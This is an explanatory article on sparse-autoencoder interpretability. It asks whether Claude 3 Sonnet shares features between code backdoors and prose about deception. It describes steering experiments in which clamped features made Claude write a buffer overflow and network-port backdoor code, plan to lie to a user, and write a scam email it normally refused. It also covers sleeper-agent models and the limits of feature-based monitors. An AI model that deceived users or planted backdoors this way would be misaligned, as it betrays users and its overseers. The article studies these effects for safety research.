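# Shared neural features for code backdoors and prose descriptions of deception

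## What is a learned feature, and what counts as sharing one?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and most of them learn from a mixture of ordinary writing and program code. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these networks compute internally. They have found internal signals that track recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge or a type of programming error. They don't yet know how broad a single signal can be, and in particular whether it can cover both code and prose.

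A login routine might check a user's password but also accept a second one, on an undocumented line. In a novel, the narrator's closest friend might turn out to be a spy. The two texts share hardly any words, yet a reader would recognise something hidden behind a trusted front in both. To determine whether both texts produce the same internal signal in a model, we have to define the signal and what counts as "the same", which is harder to define.

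### Activations, directions and superposition

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of typically thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much of the work on features uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

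The standard working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

They argue that this format suits neural networks because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

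The assumption that features are directions does not hold everywhere. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. So we cannot assume that a given model has a direction for hidden access or for betrayal.

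Models also appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the concept directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlap between rare features seldom causes interference, because those features seldom occur together. Large spaces also make it easier to fit in more features, since the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

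The price is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show what happens when someone measures concept *i* by projecting an activation onto a readout direction $v_i$. Leaving out noise, the result is

$$v_i \cdot x = (v_i \cdot d_i)\,a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot d_j)\,a_j$$

The first term is the signal. The second is cross-talk from every other concept that is present and whose direction overlaps with the readout. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For *N* directions of length 1 in *n* dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least *N*(*N* − *n*)/*n*, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. In a large model, the unavoidable overlap between any two directions can be small. With a million features in 4,000 dimensions, a related bound implies only that at least one pair has a cosine similarity (the cosine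 of the angle between them) of at least about 0.016.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. Dictionary learning estimates them from a large collection of activations, and its most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder decides how active each feature is:

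$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction along which feature *i* measures the activation, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A negative $b_i$ therefore works as a threshold, and the feature stays silent until the projection exceeds it. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

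Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The second term multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower its penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

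From here on, a feature is one such dictionary entry, a direction $d_i$ that tends to be active when some concept is present. Many papers say "latent" instead, to leave open whether the entry matches anything the model uses. A feature label is a short description that a person or another model writes based on the texts that activate the feature most.

An SAE's features are estimates, and they can be poor even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, making some directions much more frequent than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. Code backdoors are presumably rare in most training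 text, so failing to find a backdoor feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Steering and linear probes

Steering tests what a direction does by changing its strength while the model runs. The simplest form adds a multiple of a vector to the activation, turning *h* into *h* + α*v*. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this as its basic setting. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp a feature. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, replace the feature's value with a fixed number *c*, and keep the error unchanged. This turns *x* into *x* + (*c* − $f_i(x)$)$d_i$, so clamping is additive steering by an amount that varies with the feature's value at each token. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's largest observed activity; around 100 times, the model tended to produce nonsense, such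 as one token repeated indefinitely. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, which is why *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also steered along random directions, five in the main comparison and fifty at one setting.

A linear probe is fitted to labelled examples. A researcher might collect honest statements and lies, record the model's activation on each, and fit a direction such that projecting onto it separates the two groups. A simple way to get this direction is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Unlike an SAE, a probe can only find a concept that someone thought to label, and the choice of labels can decide the result. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached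 99% at one layer. Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property, because, as Shi and colleagues note, many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks.

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Security engineers and AI safety researchers often mean different things by "backdoor," so a study of one kind can be mistaken for evidence about the other.

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. A programmer who reserves one byte too few for a copied string, perhaps by miscounting, has created one. A code backdoor is a hidden way into a program or system that someone put there on purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a *backdoor* as "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system" and, more narrowly, as a malicious program that listens for commands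 on a network port. Neither definition specifies that the access was created on purpose. A definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, taken from a 2020 US commission report, includes intent by calling a backdoor an "intentionally designed vulnerability".

Spoofing is faking an identity or source so that a person or program trusts it. One example is an email with a forged sender address. The target can also be a machine, as when one computer on a network poses as another.

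A backdoored model, unlike a code backdoor, is a model that someone has trained to behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. The hidden behaviour lies in the numbers the model learned, so its program files need not contain a code backdoor. A model could involve both kinds of backdoor if, for example, it wrote clean code until a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and then started inserting code backdoors. Templeton and colleagues call a model of this type a sleeper agent, and they left it to later work to find which features are active in one.

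Intent complicates the comparison with prose, because deception requires that someone means to mislead. The secret second password and the forged email meet that condition, but the miscounted byte does not. If a feature fired equally on the password and the miscounted byte, "something is wrong with this code" would describe it better than "deceit", and any activity on the spy novel would need another explanation. Code also does not always show its author's purpose. The same missing byte could be a slip or sabotage, and those lines alone don't give a model enough information to distinguish the two.

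### Four strengths of sharing

When a researcher runs an SAE on both the login routine and the novel, the claim that the model "uses the same feature" for both could mean four different things. Evidence for one often doesn't establish another.

In the most direct sense, two texts share a feature when it is active on both, in this case on the line with the second password and on the page where the friend's cover breaks. Templeton and colleagues reported a related pattern, called concrete-abstract generalization, in which a security-vulnerability feature responded both to instances of vulnerabilities and to discussion of them. The spy novel neither contains nor discusses a software backdoor, so a feature active on both texts would have to track something more general, such as concealment or abused trust.

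Sharing can also mean that two different features have similar directions. For example, the dictionary might hold a code-backdoor feature and a betrayal feature whose directions have a high cosine similarity. Measuring this requires only the SAE's weights and no text, so it establishes little about how the features are used. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the measure does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens, or whether one changes the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes dictionary entries that have the correct direction but a faulty detector, so they never activate when the concept is present.

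Two features can also fire together often, whatever their directions. This can easily happen by accident here because security writers often use metaphors. An article that compares a software backdoor to a traitor opening the city gates would activate both the code feature and the prose feature, even if the model represented the two ideas separately. The absence of co-firing is equally hard to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes features that each cover a different region of a single family of concepts and rarely fire at the same time. A code feature and a prose feature could be related in this way, since few passages are both code and fiction.

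Neither similar direction nor co-firing implies the other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that an SAE can reconstruct its activations perfectly while two of its features have identical directions and uncorrelated activity, or perpendicular directions and perfectly correlated activity. A study of code and prose could easily miss the first case. If the SAE had one feature for backdoors and another for betrayal, with identical directions but neither active on both texts, a search for shared activity would find nothing. Yet both features would add the same vector to the activation, differing only in strength, and later layers could not distinguish which feature it came from.

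The most demanding form of sharing is shared effect, where a single feature is active in both settings and affects the model's behaviour in both. Raising it while the model writes a login routine should make hidden access more likely, and raising it while the model writes a story should make a false friend more likely. Lowering it should have the opposite effects. Neither shared activity nor similar direction guarantees this. The layers after the SAE can change the angle between two directions, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* notes, so features that look nearly parallel at one layer may affect the output differently. On the six-level scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features, reading a concept from the activations supports a claim at the first or second level, while changing behaviour by intervening on a feature, through the pathway the researcher has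 proposed, supports one at the fifth.

### Why a weak response is not enough

A researcher can test for shared activity by checking whether one feature is above zero on both texts. This seems the easiest of the four to establish, but a small calculation shows a problem with the test.

Imagine a layer with only two dimensions. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ be the direction for hidden access in code and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ the direction for betrayal in a story. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The model processes the spy novel and produces an activation of strength 10 along $d_2$, with no hidden-access component at all:

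$$x = 10\,d_2 = (6, 8)$$

Suppose the hidden-access feature has $w_1 = d_1$ and $b_1 = -4$ in the encoder formula, so it is active only when the projection on $d_1$ exceeds 4. The projection of *x* on $d_1$ is 6, so the feature's activity is ReLU(6 − 4) = 2, even though hidden access is absent. If hidden access had been present at strength 10 and betrayal absent, the activity would have been 6, three times the false reading.

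Raising the threshold to 6 would remove the false reading, but the feature would then also miss every real case of strength 6 or below. Changing the encoder direction works better. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, so a feature that uses it as its encoder direction does not respond to the novel. SAE training favours changes of this kind because false readings raise the loss. For example, reporting 2 units of $d_1$ on top of 10 units of $d_2$ gives (8, 8) instead of (6, 8). In superposition, though, the correction is usually incomplete, because there are more concepts than dimensions and an encoder direction generally cannot be perpendicular to every concept the feature should ignore.

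The overlap of 0.6 is deliberately large. A shortage of dimensions would force far less overlap than this in a big model, so two real features this close would need a separate explanation. But small overlaps add up. If 300 other features are active at equal strength in a 4,000-dimensional layer, and their directions are random, their combined cross-talk on any one readout is typically about 0.27 of a single feature's strength, and a low threshold would let some of that through.

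Interference is also only one possible explanation for a weak activation. Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations in Claude 3 Sonnet were less specific than strong ones, and they offered several possible reasons besides overlapping directions. Activation strength might scale with the model's confidence that a concept is present. A feature might respond faintly to related ideas, as their Golden Gate Bridge feature appeared to do for other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have separated the features badly, or the label might be slightly off. Any of these could explain a faint response to the novel, so that response does not prove that the model shares a feature between betrayal and backdoors.

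It also doesn't prove that the overlap is harmless. The activation does contain 6 units along $d_1$, and a later layer that measures along $d_1$ will pick them up just as the SAE did. An intervention is needed to determine whether they then change what the model writes.

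## What did Claude 3 Sonnet's features respond to?

The question of whether code and prose share features for deception goes back to the Claude 3 Sonnet study, which Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. They found one feature that is active on both insecure code and writing about it, and another that is active on both writing about backdoors and pictures of devices such as hidden cameras. They also listed separate features for betrayal, traps, secrecy and trickery. The paper gives no example of a betrayal feature responding to code, or of the backdoor feature responding to a code backdoor that the surrounding text doesn't name.

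### How the researchers searched

Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 4 March 2024, which had been fine-tuned into a chat assistant. They took activations only from the residual stream halfway through the model. Analysing it took less compute than analysing the model's other internal layers, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The residual stream should also contain concepts that the model builds across several earlier layers. A concept that the model finishes computing in a later layer could be missing or incomplete there.

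Each feature has a name such as 1M/570621, which means entry 570,621 in the dictionary of about 1 million features. The three dictionaries came from separate training runs, so entries with the same number are unrelated.

The researchers trained the SAEs on text similar to part of Claude's training data, without images or chat-format conversations. To see what a feature responds to, they ran public text through the model and displayed some of the 20 passages that activated the feature most. This text came from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and from most of The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Many of the displayed passages read like forum comments or film dialogue. The researchers picked the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

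The researchers couldn't read through millions of features, so they searched for relevant ones. Usually they wrote one or a few prompts about a concept and looked at which features were most active. They often added unrelated prompts and discarded any feature that was active on those too. This was especially important for images, because some features responded strongly to many pictures regardless of content. For example, they removed features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift before looking at which ones responded to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

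A search like this can find a feature that matches a concept the researcher already has in mind, so the results are best read as showing that such features exist. The search can't measure how common they are, or how many plausible examples fail to activate them.

### The unsafe-code feature

The researchers found 1M/570621, which they call the unsafe-code feature, more systematically. They recorded the activity of the SAE's features on a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples. They then fitted a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and used it to look for features that distinguish them. They adapted the examples from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on backdoored models by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

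The feature is active on vulnerable code, abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, and images of people bypassing security measures. The search selected the feature for its response to vulnerable code, so that response is unsurprising. Its response to abstract discussion is more informative, because the classifier had been given only code. This response is also the paper's main example of concrete-abstract generalization.

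The images suggest that the feature covers more than software. A description like "a protection that someone can get around" would fit the code, the discussion and the pictures, but that is still very different from deceit. The classifier's two categories, "secure" and "vulnerable", do not separate honest mistakes from sabotage, so the search did not favor features that track intent.

Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature to 5 times its highest observed activity while the model wrote a short C program that copies the string "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory and prints it. The string has 13 characters, but the copy needs 14 bytes because C marks the end of every string with an extra byte. Without steering, Claude's program reserved 14 bytes. With the feature clamped, the program reserved 13 but still copied 14, so the last byte landed outside the reserved memory. This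 classic vulnerability is called a buffer overflow. The steered program also never released the memory.

This result supports the label "unsafe code", though a single program is weak evidence. The steered program differs from the other only in what it omits, which is the "+ 1", the instruction to release the memory, and a line break in the printed text. Steering might cause the same omissions just by making the model more careless. Steering along random directions of the same strength would help to rule this out, but the paper reports no such comparison for this feature. Even if the effect is specific to security, a missing byte can be an honest mistake, and nothing in the steered program suggests an attempt to hide it.

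### The backdoor feature

The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, comes from the largest dictionary. It responds to discussions of backdoors in code and to images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types) and jewelry with a concealed USB drive.

These pictures are the closest the paper comes to showing that a security feature tracks concealment in general. The SAE's training data contained no images, and a necklace with a USB drive in it has no obvious connection to software access. If the feature tracked only the word "backdoor" or the topic of computer security, we would not expect it to respond to that necklace.

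However, every kind of picture on the list involves covert electronics, so the narrower label "gadgets for spying and smuggling data" would fit them about as well as "concealment" does. The keylogger advertisements may also contain text that reveals the topic. And because the researchers chose the images by hand, we don't know how the feature responds to other hidden things. Pictures of a trapdoor under a rug, a forged passport or a man with a knife behind his back would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because they show concealment or deception without spying gadgets.

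This feature responds to people discussing backdoors. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Claude wrote code that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it. This is hard to explain as general sloppiness, because the model added a working backdoor mechanism. Of the four strengths of sharing, the result is evidence for an effect in code from a direction identified through its response to prose.

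Claude did little to hide the backdoor it wrote under steering. It added helpful comments and gave variables names like "socket_backdoor", whereas someone trying to get a backdoor past a reviewer would choose names that look routine. The output looks more like a textbook illustration of a backdoor than an attempt to deceive, as one might expect if the feature mostly tracks discussion of backdoors. One output is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that the feature represents an intent to conceal.

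### Features for betrayal, secrecy and trickery

Templeton and colleagues also found many features related to deception between people. Most of them appear only in a long appendix of labels. Claude wrote most of these labels and the researchers wrote the rest. The table lists the features most relevant to the comparison with code, starting with the two security features.

| Feature | What the paper reports it responding to | Published steering result |
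|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code, 1M/570621 | Vulnerable code, discussion of vulnerabilities, images of people bypassing security | C program with a buffer overflow |
| Backdoors, 34M/1385669 | Discussion of backdoors, images of covert devices | Code that opens a port, with "backdoor" in variable names |
| Phishing or spoofing, 1M/947328 | Descriptions of such attacks (label only) | None |
| Traps, 1M/442506 | Traps or surprise attacks (label only) | None |
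| Betrayal, 1M/671917 | Betrayal, double-crossing, friends turning on each other (label only) | None |
| Fooling others, 34M/25989927 | People fooling, tricking or deceiving others (label only) | None |
| Hidden danger, 1M/705666 | Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath (label only) | None |
| Secrecy, 1M/268551 | Passages about covert operations, anonymity and secret orders | A plan to lie to the user |
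| Treacherous turns, 34M/29589962 | Passages about people or companies that change course once they have what they want | None |

The betrayal feature would presumably respond to the spy novel from the earlier example. The hidden-danger feature seems the most likely link to code, because its label would also describe a harmless-looking login routine with a second password. The phishing feature is already about security, but phishing emails deceive people, and it is unclear from the feature's label whether it responds to a program that forges the source of network traffic.

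The paper prints some of the passages that most strongly activate the features for secrecy and treacherous turns. The secrecy passages include a line about "black ops", a comment on giving money under a pseudonym, and a complaint that secret laws or court orders can compel companies to act. In another, a speaker insists that blood must flow "only in the shadows". These passages include a donor's discretion as well as sinister secrets, so the feature can't simply mean deceit. The paper labels it "secrecy or discreetness".

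"Treacherous turn" is a term from AI safety for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. The passages that most activate the "treacherous turn" feature are about more ordinary situations, such as a company accused of a bait-and-switch during an acquisition, platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market, and a prosecutor who might break a promise after a defendant confesses. The appendix labels the feature more broadly, as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. That pattern also fits a backdoored model and a program with malicious code that runs only after a certain date, but the paper does not test the feature on either.

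A neighbouring feature, 34M/24580545, responds to people biding their time, such as a man who waits nearly ten years for revenge. The appendix also lists features for getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, for spying on people, and for understanding hidden meanings. So the dictionaries split deception into many features. Anthropic's summary of the work for a general audience also separated code backdoors from secrecy, listing backdoors among capabilities with misuse potential and secrecy among potentially problematic AI behaviours.

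The split into separate entries doesn't settle whether any of the deception features respond to code. Two features in the same dictionary can be active on the same token, and the paper doesn't report how often the betrayal and unsafe-code features are active together. The betrayal feature is even harder to compare with the backdoor feature because they come from different dictionaries (1M and 34M, respectively), so they would be separate entries even if they had the same direction.

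### Deception in the model's own answers

The secrecy feature responded most strongly to other people's secrets, in forum posts and film dialogue, but it also affected Claude's own plans. When the researchers clamped it to 5 times its highest observed activity and let Claude reason on a scratchpad, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

The researchers found a similar connection without starting from a feature for deception. They asked Claude to forget a word they had given it. A model of this type cannot forget something that is still in its input, but Claude normally claims to have done so. Just before Claude answered, 1M/284095, a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas, was active. The passages that activate it most strongly include characters in a "quandary" and someone who feels "so torn". When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude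 revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping 1M/560566, a feature for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

A third case is a feature that is active when Claude reads a scam email. Anthropic suggests that it ordinarily helps the model recognise scams. Claude normally refused to write an email requesting money, but with this feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000 and promising to repay the money with interest. If Anthropic is right, the same feature helps Claude both detect deceptive text and write it.

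These experiments show that features that respond to prose can influence the model's behavior, which makes it more plausible that they could also influence its code. But all three experiments used ordinary language. An obvious next step, which the paper doesn't include, would have been to clamp the secrecy feature while Claude wrote a login routine and check the routine for anything undocumented. The paper also doesn't include the reverse experiment, clamping the backdoor feature while Claude wrote a short story to see whether the characters became more treacherous.

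Templeton and colleagues also say they usually had to clamp features above any value they had observed to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, so changing one alone has a weaker effect. If so, clamping a secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum shows what effects the feature can have, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary lie at its normal strength.

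### What the examples leave untested

The paper's evidence supports two overlaps. One feature responds to both vulnerable code and prose about vulnerabilities, and another responds to both prose about backdoors and pictures of covert devices. The prose in both cases is about security, not false friends or broken promises, so neither overlap establishes the broader link between code and human deceit.

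Even the narrower link between talk of backdoors and backdoor code is only partly established. Steering shows that the feature can make Claude write a backdoor, but not that the feature responds when Claude reads one. To show that, the researchers would have needed a program that contains a backdoor but never mentions it. For example, they could have taken the login routine with its second password, removed the comments, given every variable a neutral name, and compared the feature's activity on this code and on a version without the backdoor. The code that Claude wrote under steering can't serve as this test because it contains the word "backdoor", and the feature might respond only to the word.

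The online feature browser that accompanies the paper might contain examples of this kind. It provides more passages for each feature, including a random sample across different levels of activity, which helps readers learn what a feature usually responds to. It is less useful for testing a rare combination, because unlabelled code backdoors are presumably scarce in public text and a random sample could easily contain none. The browser could therefore show mostly film dialogue for a betrayal feature that responds to every such backdoor. If a code passage did appear at low activity, it could be interference and would need the same checks as any other weak response.

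*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a label based on a feature's strongest examples can be misleading for the rest. Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues had used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 passages matched the label, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The critique's estimate, made by eye from their graph, is that the feature is clearly about the bridge in fewer than 10% of the cases where it is active at all. In the median case, the rating was "irrelevant".

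A commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point, and they found that strong activations matched the labels well. This is reassuring for a feature about a bridge but less so for the betrayal feature, because the ratings covered only four features with simple subjects, none of them related to security or deception. The researchers also had no rigorous way to measure when a feature fails to activate even though its concept is present. There is therefore no published measure of how well the betrayal feature's label fits or what the feature misses.

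The same critique also compared 22 safety-related features from the 1M dictionary with the 34M list. It found no counterparts for phishing, traps or betrayal, but matched the hidden-danger feature to the one for fooling others. A commenter pointed out that the published list was probably incomplete and was 80% confident that at least some counterparts existed. The missing entries are therefore weak evidence about the dictionaries, and even weaker evidence about what Claude 3 Sonnet represents.

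### Which features lie close together?

Two features could also overlap by having similar directions. Templeton and colleagues ranked the neighbours of several features by cosine similarity and found that nearby features usually had related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for tourist attractions in other regions were further away.

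Two of their neighbourhoods are relevant to deception because they span different subjects. Most of the features near one for immunology concerned diseases, organs and vaccines, but a distinct group concerned legal and social immunity. Anthropic reports that the neighbours of the inner-conflict feature include features for relationship breakups, divided loyalties and logical inconsistencies. Descriptions of breakups and of contradictions in arguments share little vocabulary, so the closeness of these features suggests that the model's directions partly reflect abstract structure. Anthropic speculates that this might explain why Claude is good at analogies and metaphors.

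By the same reasoning, a backdoor feature and a betrayal feature could well be neighbours, since both involve abused trust, but the paper doesn't map the features around either one. A map alone would not be conclusive. In the immunology example, legal immunity and immunity to measles share both a word and an idea, and the closeness of their features doesn't show which of the two is responsible. A similar ambiguity would arise with "backdoor", "trap" and "Trojan", which also have literal meanings outside computing.

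### Features compared with few-shot steering vectors

The researchers also asked whether these steering effects required an SAE. They tried a simpler method, similar to how a linear probe can be built. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of only one or two examples with a concept, then subtracted the same average for one or two examples without it. They added the resulting few-shot steering vector to the model's activations at various strengths.

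The researchers tried few-shot vectors on seven concepts for which steering with a feature had already worked. For gender bias and agreement, the few-shot vector worked about as well as the feature. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature steered the model usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that most activated directions built in this way, but could not interpret any of the directions.

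A likely reason is that two short examples differ in many ways besides the intended concept. If one passage is about a covert operation and the other is about a public meeting, the difference between their activations includes secrecy, but also the military, local politics and the wording of the last sentence. An SAE feature has an advantage because it is learned from a large amount of text, where secrecy occurs in many settings. This matters especially when comparing code with prose, because a vector made from a few programs could easily represent "Python" or "networking" as well as "hidden".

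The comparison was uneven, however. The seven concepts were chosen because features had succeeded at them, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the few-shot vectors by hand and judged the results informally. They acknowledge that with more examples, other methods may match or beat SAE features. They think the main benefit of dictionary learning is that it can reveal directions nobody thought to look for, as it did with inner conflict in the forgetting experiment.

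### The hope of catching concrete cases

Templeton and colleagues thought concrete-abstract generalization might be useful for safety. A developer can't collect examples of every harmful thing a model might do, but people have written about many of them. The researchers hoped that an SAE trained on text that includes abstract discussion of a danger would learn features that also respond to specific instances of it. A feature learned from articles about backdoors could then activate when a model starts to write one, alerting the developer.

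The unsafe-code feature is encouraging, but it doesn't really test whether a feature learned only from discussion of vulnerabilities would respond to vulnerable code. The SAE's training text evidently included code, since the same dictionaries contain features for programming syntax, and some of that code was presumably vulnerable. The feature could have formed from both vulnerable code and discussion of it. A proper test would remove the vulnerable code from the SAE's training text, keep the discussion, and check whether the resulting feature still responds to vulnerable code.

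Generalization to images comes closer to such a test, because the SAE was trained without any images. This generalization comes largely from the model. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as input, and if it already represents a picture of a hidden camera similarly to a description of one, an SAE trained on the descriptions will respond to both. Likewise, an SAE can generalize from discussion of backdoors to backdoored code only if the model represents the two similarly, which has to be checked for each concept.

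The researchers called these observations "very preliminary" and said they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety. They were not surprised that the features exist, since Claude was trained on countless stories of people betraying each other. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in practice. A feature for betrayal shows at most that a model has the concept, and they considered it more important to learn when such features become active. They also said their interpretation could be wrong because the SAE might group fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty in misleading ways, or because a feature might have effects that its activity on text does not predict. They had seen no evidence of either problem but did not rule them out.

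*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a system that shuts down a model whenever a certain feature is active would produce many false alarms, and that a higher threshold would miss some real cases. Concrete-abstract generalization makes this harder because even a strong activation can have an innocent cause. The backdoor feature responds to discussion of backdoors, so it would presumably be active while a model explained to a student how they work or helped an engineer remove one. A monitor would need some further signal to distinguish these cases from a model planting a backdoor.

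## Why would a model use one feature for code and prose?

Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe-code feature responds both to vulnerable programs and to writing about vulnerabilities. Nobody designed it to do so, and such a feature could arise in at least three ways. Using one feature for both might save space in the model, some training texts might put code next to a description of it, or the same words might appear in both code and prose. These explanations lead to different predictions about the login routine and the spy novel.

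### Three explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that a model has limited room for directions, so training may favour one direction for "hidden function behind a harmless surface" over two separate ones if it improves predictions in both code and fiction. The benefit of sharing shrinks as the text that follows differs more between the two settings, because later layers then need more information about which setting they are in. For example, a novel probably turns to anger or grief after the friend is exposed, while a program probably continues with more code after the line with the second password.

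An SAE can also combine related concepts into one feature, because its dictionary is limited and its training penalises active features. Templeton and colleagues found a "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary that split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A single feature for code and prose might also split in a larger dictionary, so it could reflect the dictionary's size more than the model's own reuse of one representation.

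The second explanation is bridging text, which puts code alongside prose about it. A security advisory often quotes the faulty lines and describes what an attacker could do with them. Commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes), comments and forum threads similarly pair code with descriptions. Linking the two helps a model predict either from the other, and doesn't require a general idea of concealment. Programmers' comments seem to help models learn. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) describes earlier work in which Song and colleagues improved performance by increasing the density of comments in the training data. This result concerns performance and doesn't show that the models formed shared features.

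The third explanation is that a feature could respond mainly to words that occur in both code and prose, such as "backdoor", "trap", "spoof" and "inject". Such a feature would also respond to harmless uses, such as "dependency injection", a routine way of supplying a program with the components it needs, and "trap", a standard command for handling signals in Unix shell scripts.

| Explanation | Login routine with neutral names and no comments | Spy novel with no security vocabulary | Model trained without texts that mix code and prose |
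|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Feature active | Feature active | Sharing could still arise |
| Bridging text | Active if people often write about this kind of backdoor | Probably inactive | Sharing weakens |
| Shared words | Inactive | Active only at words such as "trap" | Sharing survives wherever the words do |

The explanations can also combine. An advisory that uses the word "backdoor" provides both a shared word and text that connects code with prose, and the resulting link could later help the model make other predictions.

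### The semantic hub experiments

The best-known argument that models process code and prose in a common space comes from *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, arithmetic, code or images. It also proposes that this space is partly readable through the model's dominant training language, usually English.

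Their main tool is the logit lens. A model normally turns an activation into predictions only after its last layer, by comparing the activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison early. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $O$ is the matrix of token vectors, the readout is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(O h_\ell)$$

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If English words receive high probabilities halfway through a Python program, the activation there points towards those words, even if the model then writes correct Python.

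Wu and colleagues examined Llama 2's activations at 6,923 commas inside Python lists. In the middle layers, the activations were closer to the word "and" than to the token that actually came next. In the final layers, they were closer to the actual next token. This suggests that the model treats a Python list partly as an English one. A simpler explanation could be that the comma itself prompts "and", since commas often come before that word in English lists. "And" also scored higher than "or" and "not", but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because "and" is the most common of the three in lists.

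The results of their second experiment are harder to explain by punctuation. A function has named inputs, such as "start" and "end", and code that calls the function supplies a value or expression for each. For 540 inputs, the researchers compared the activation just before the input with the input's name and with the expression supplied. The activation was closer to the name in the early and middle layers, and moved towards the expression only near the last layer. So Llama 2 seems to represent an input's role before it represents the specific expression to write.

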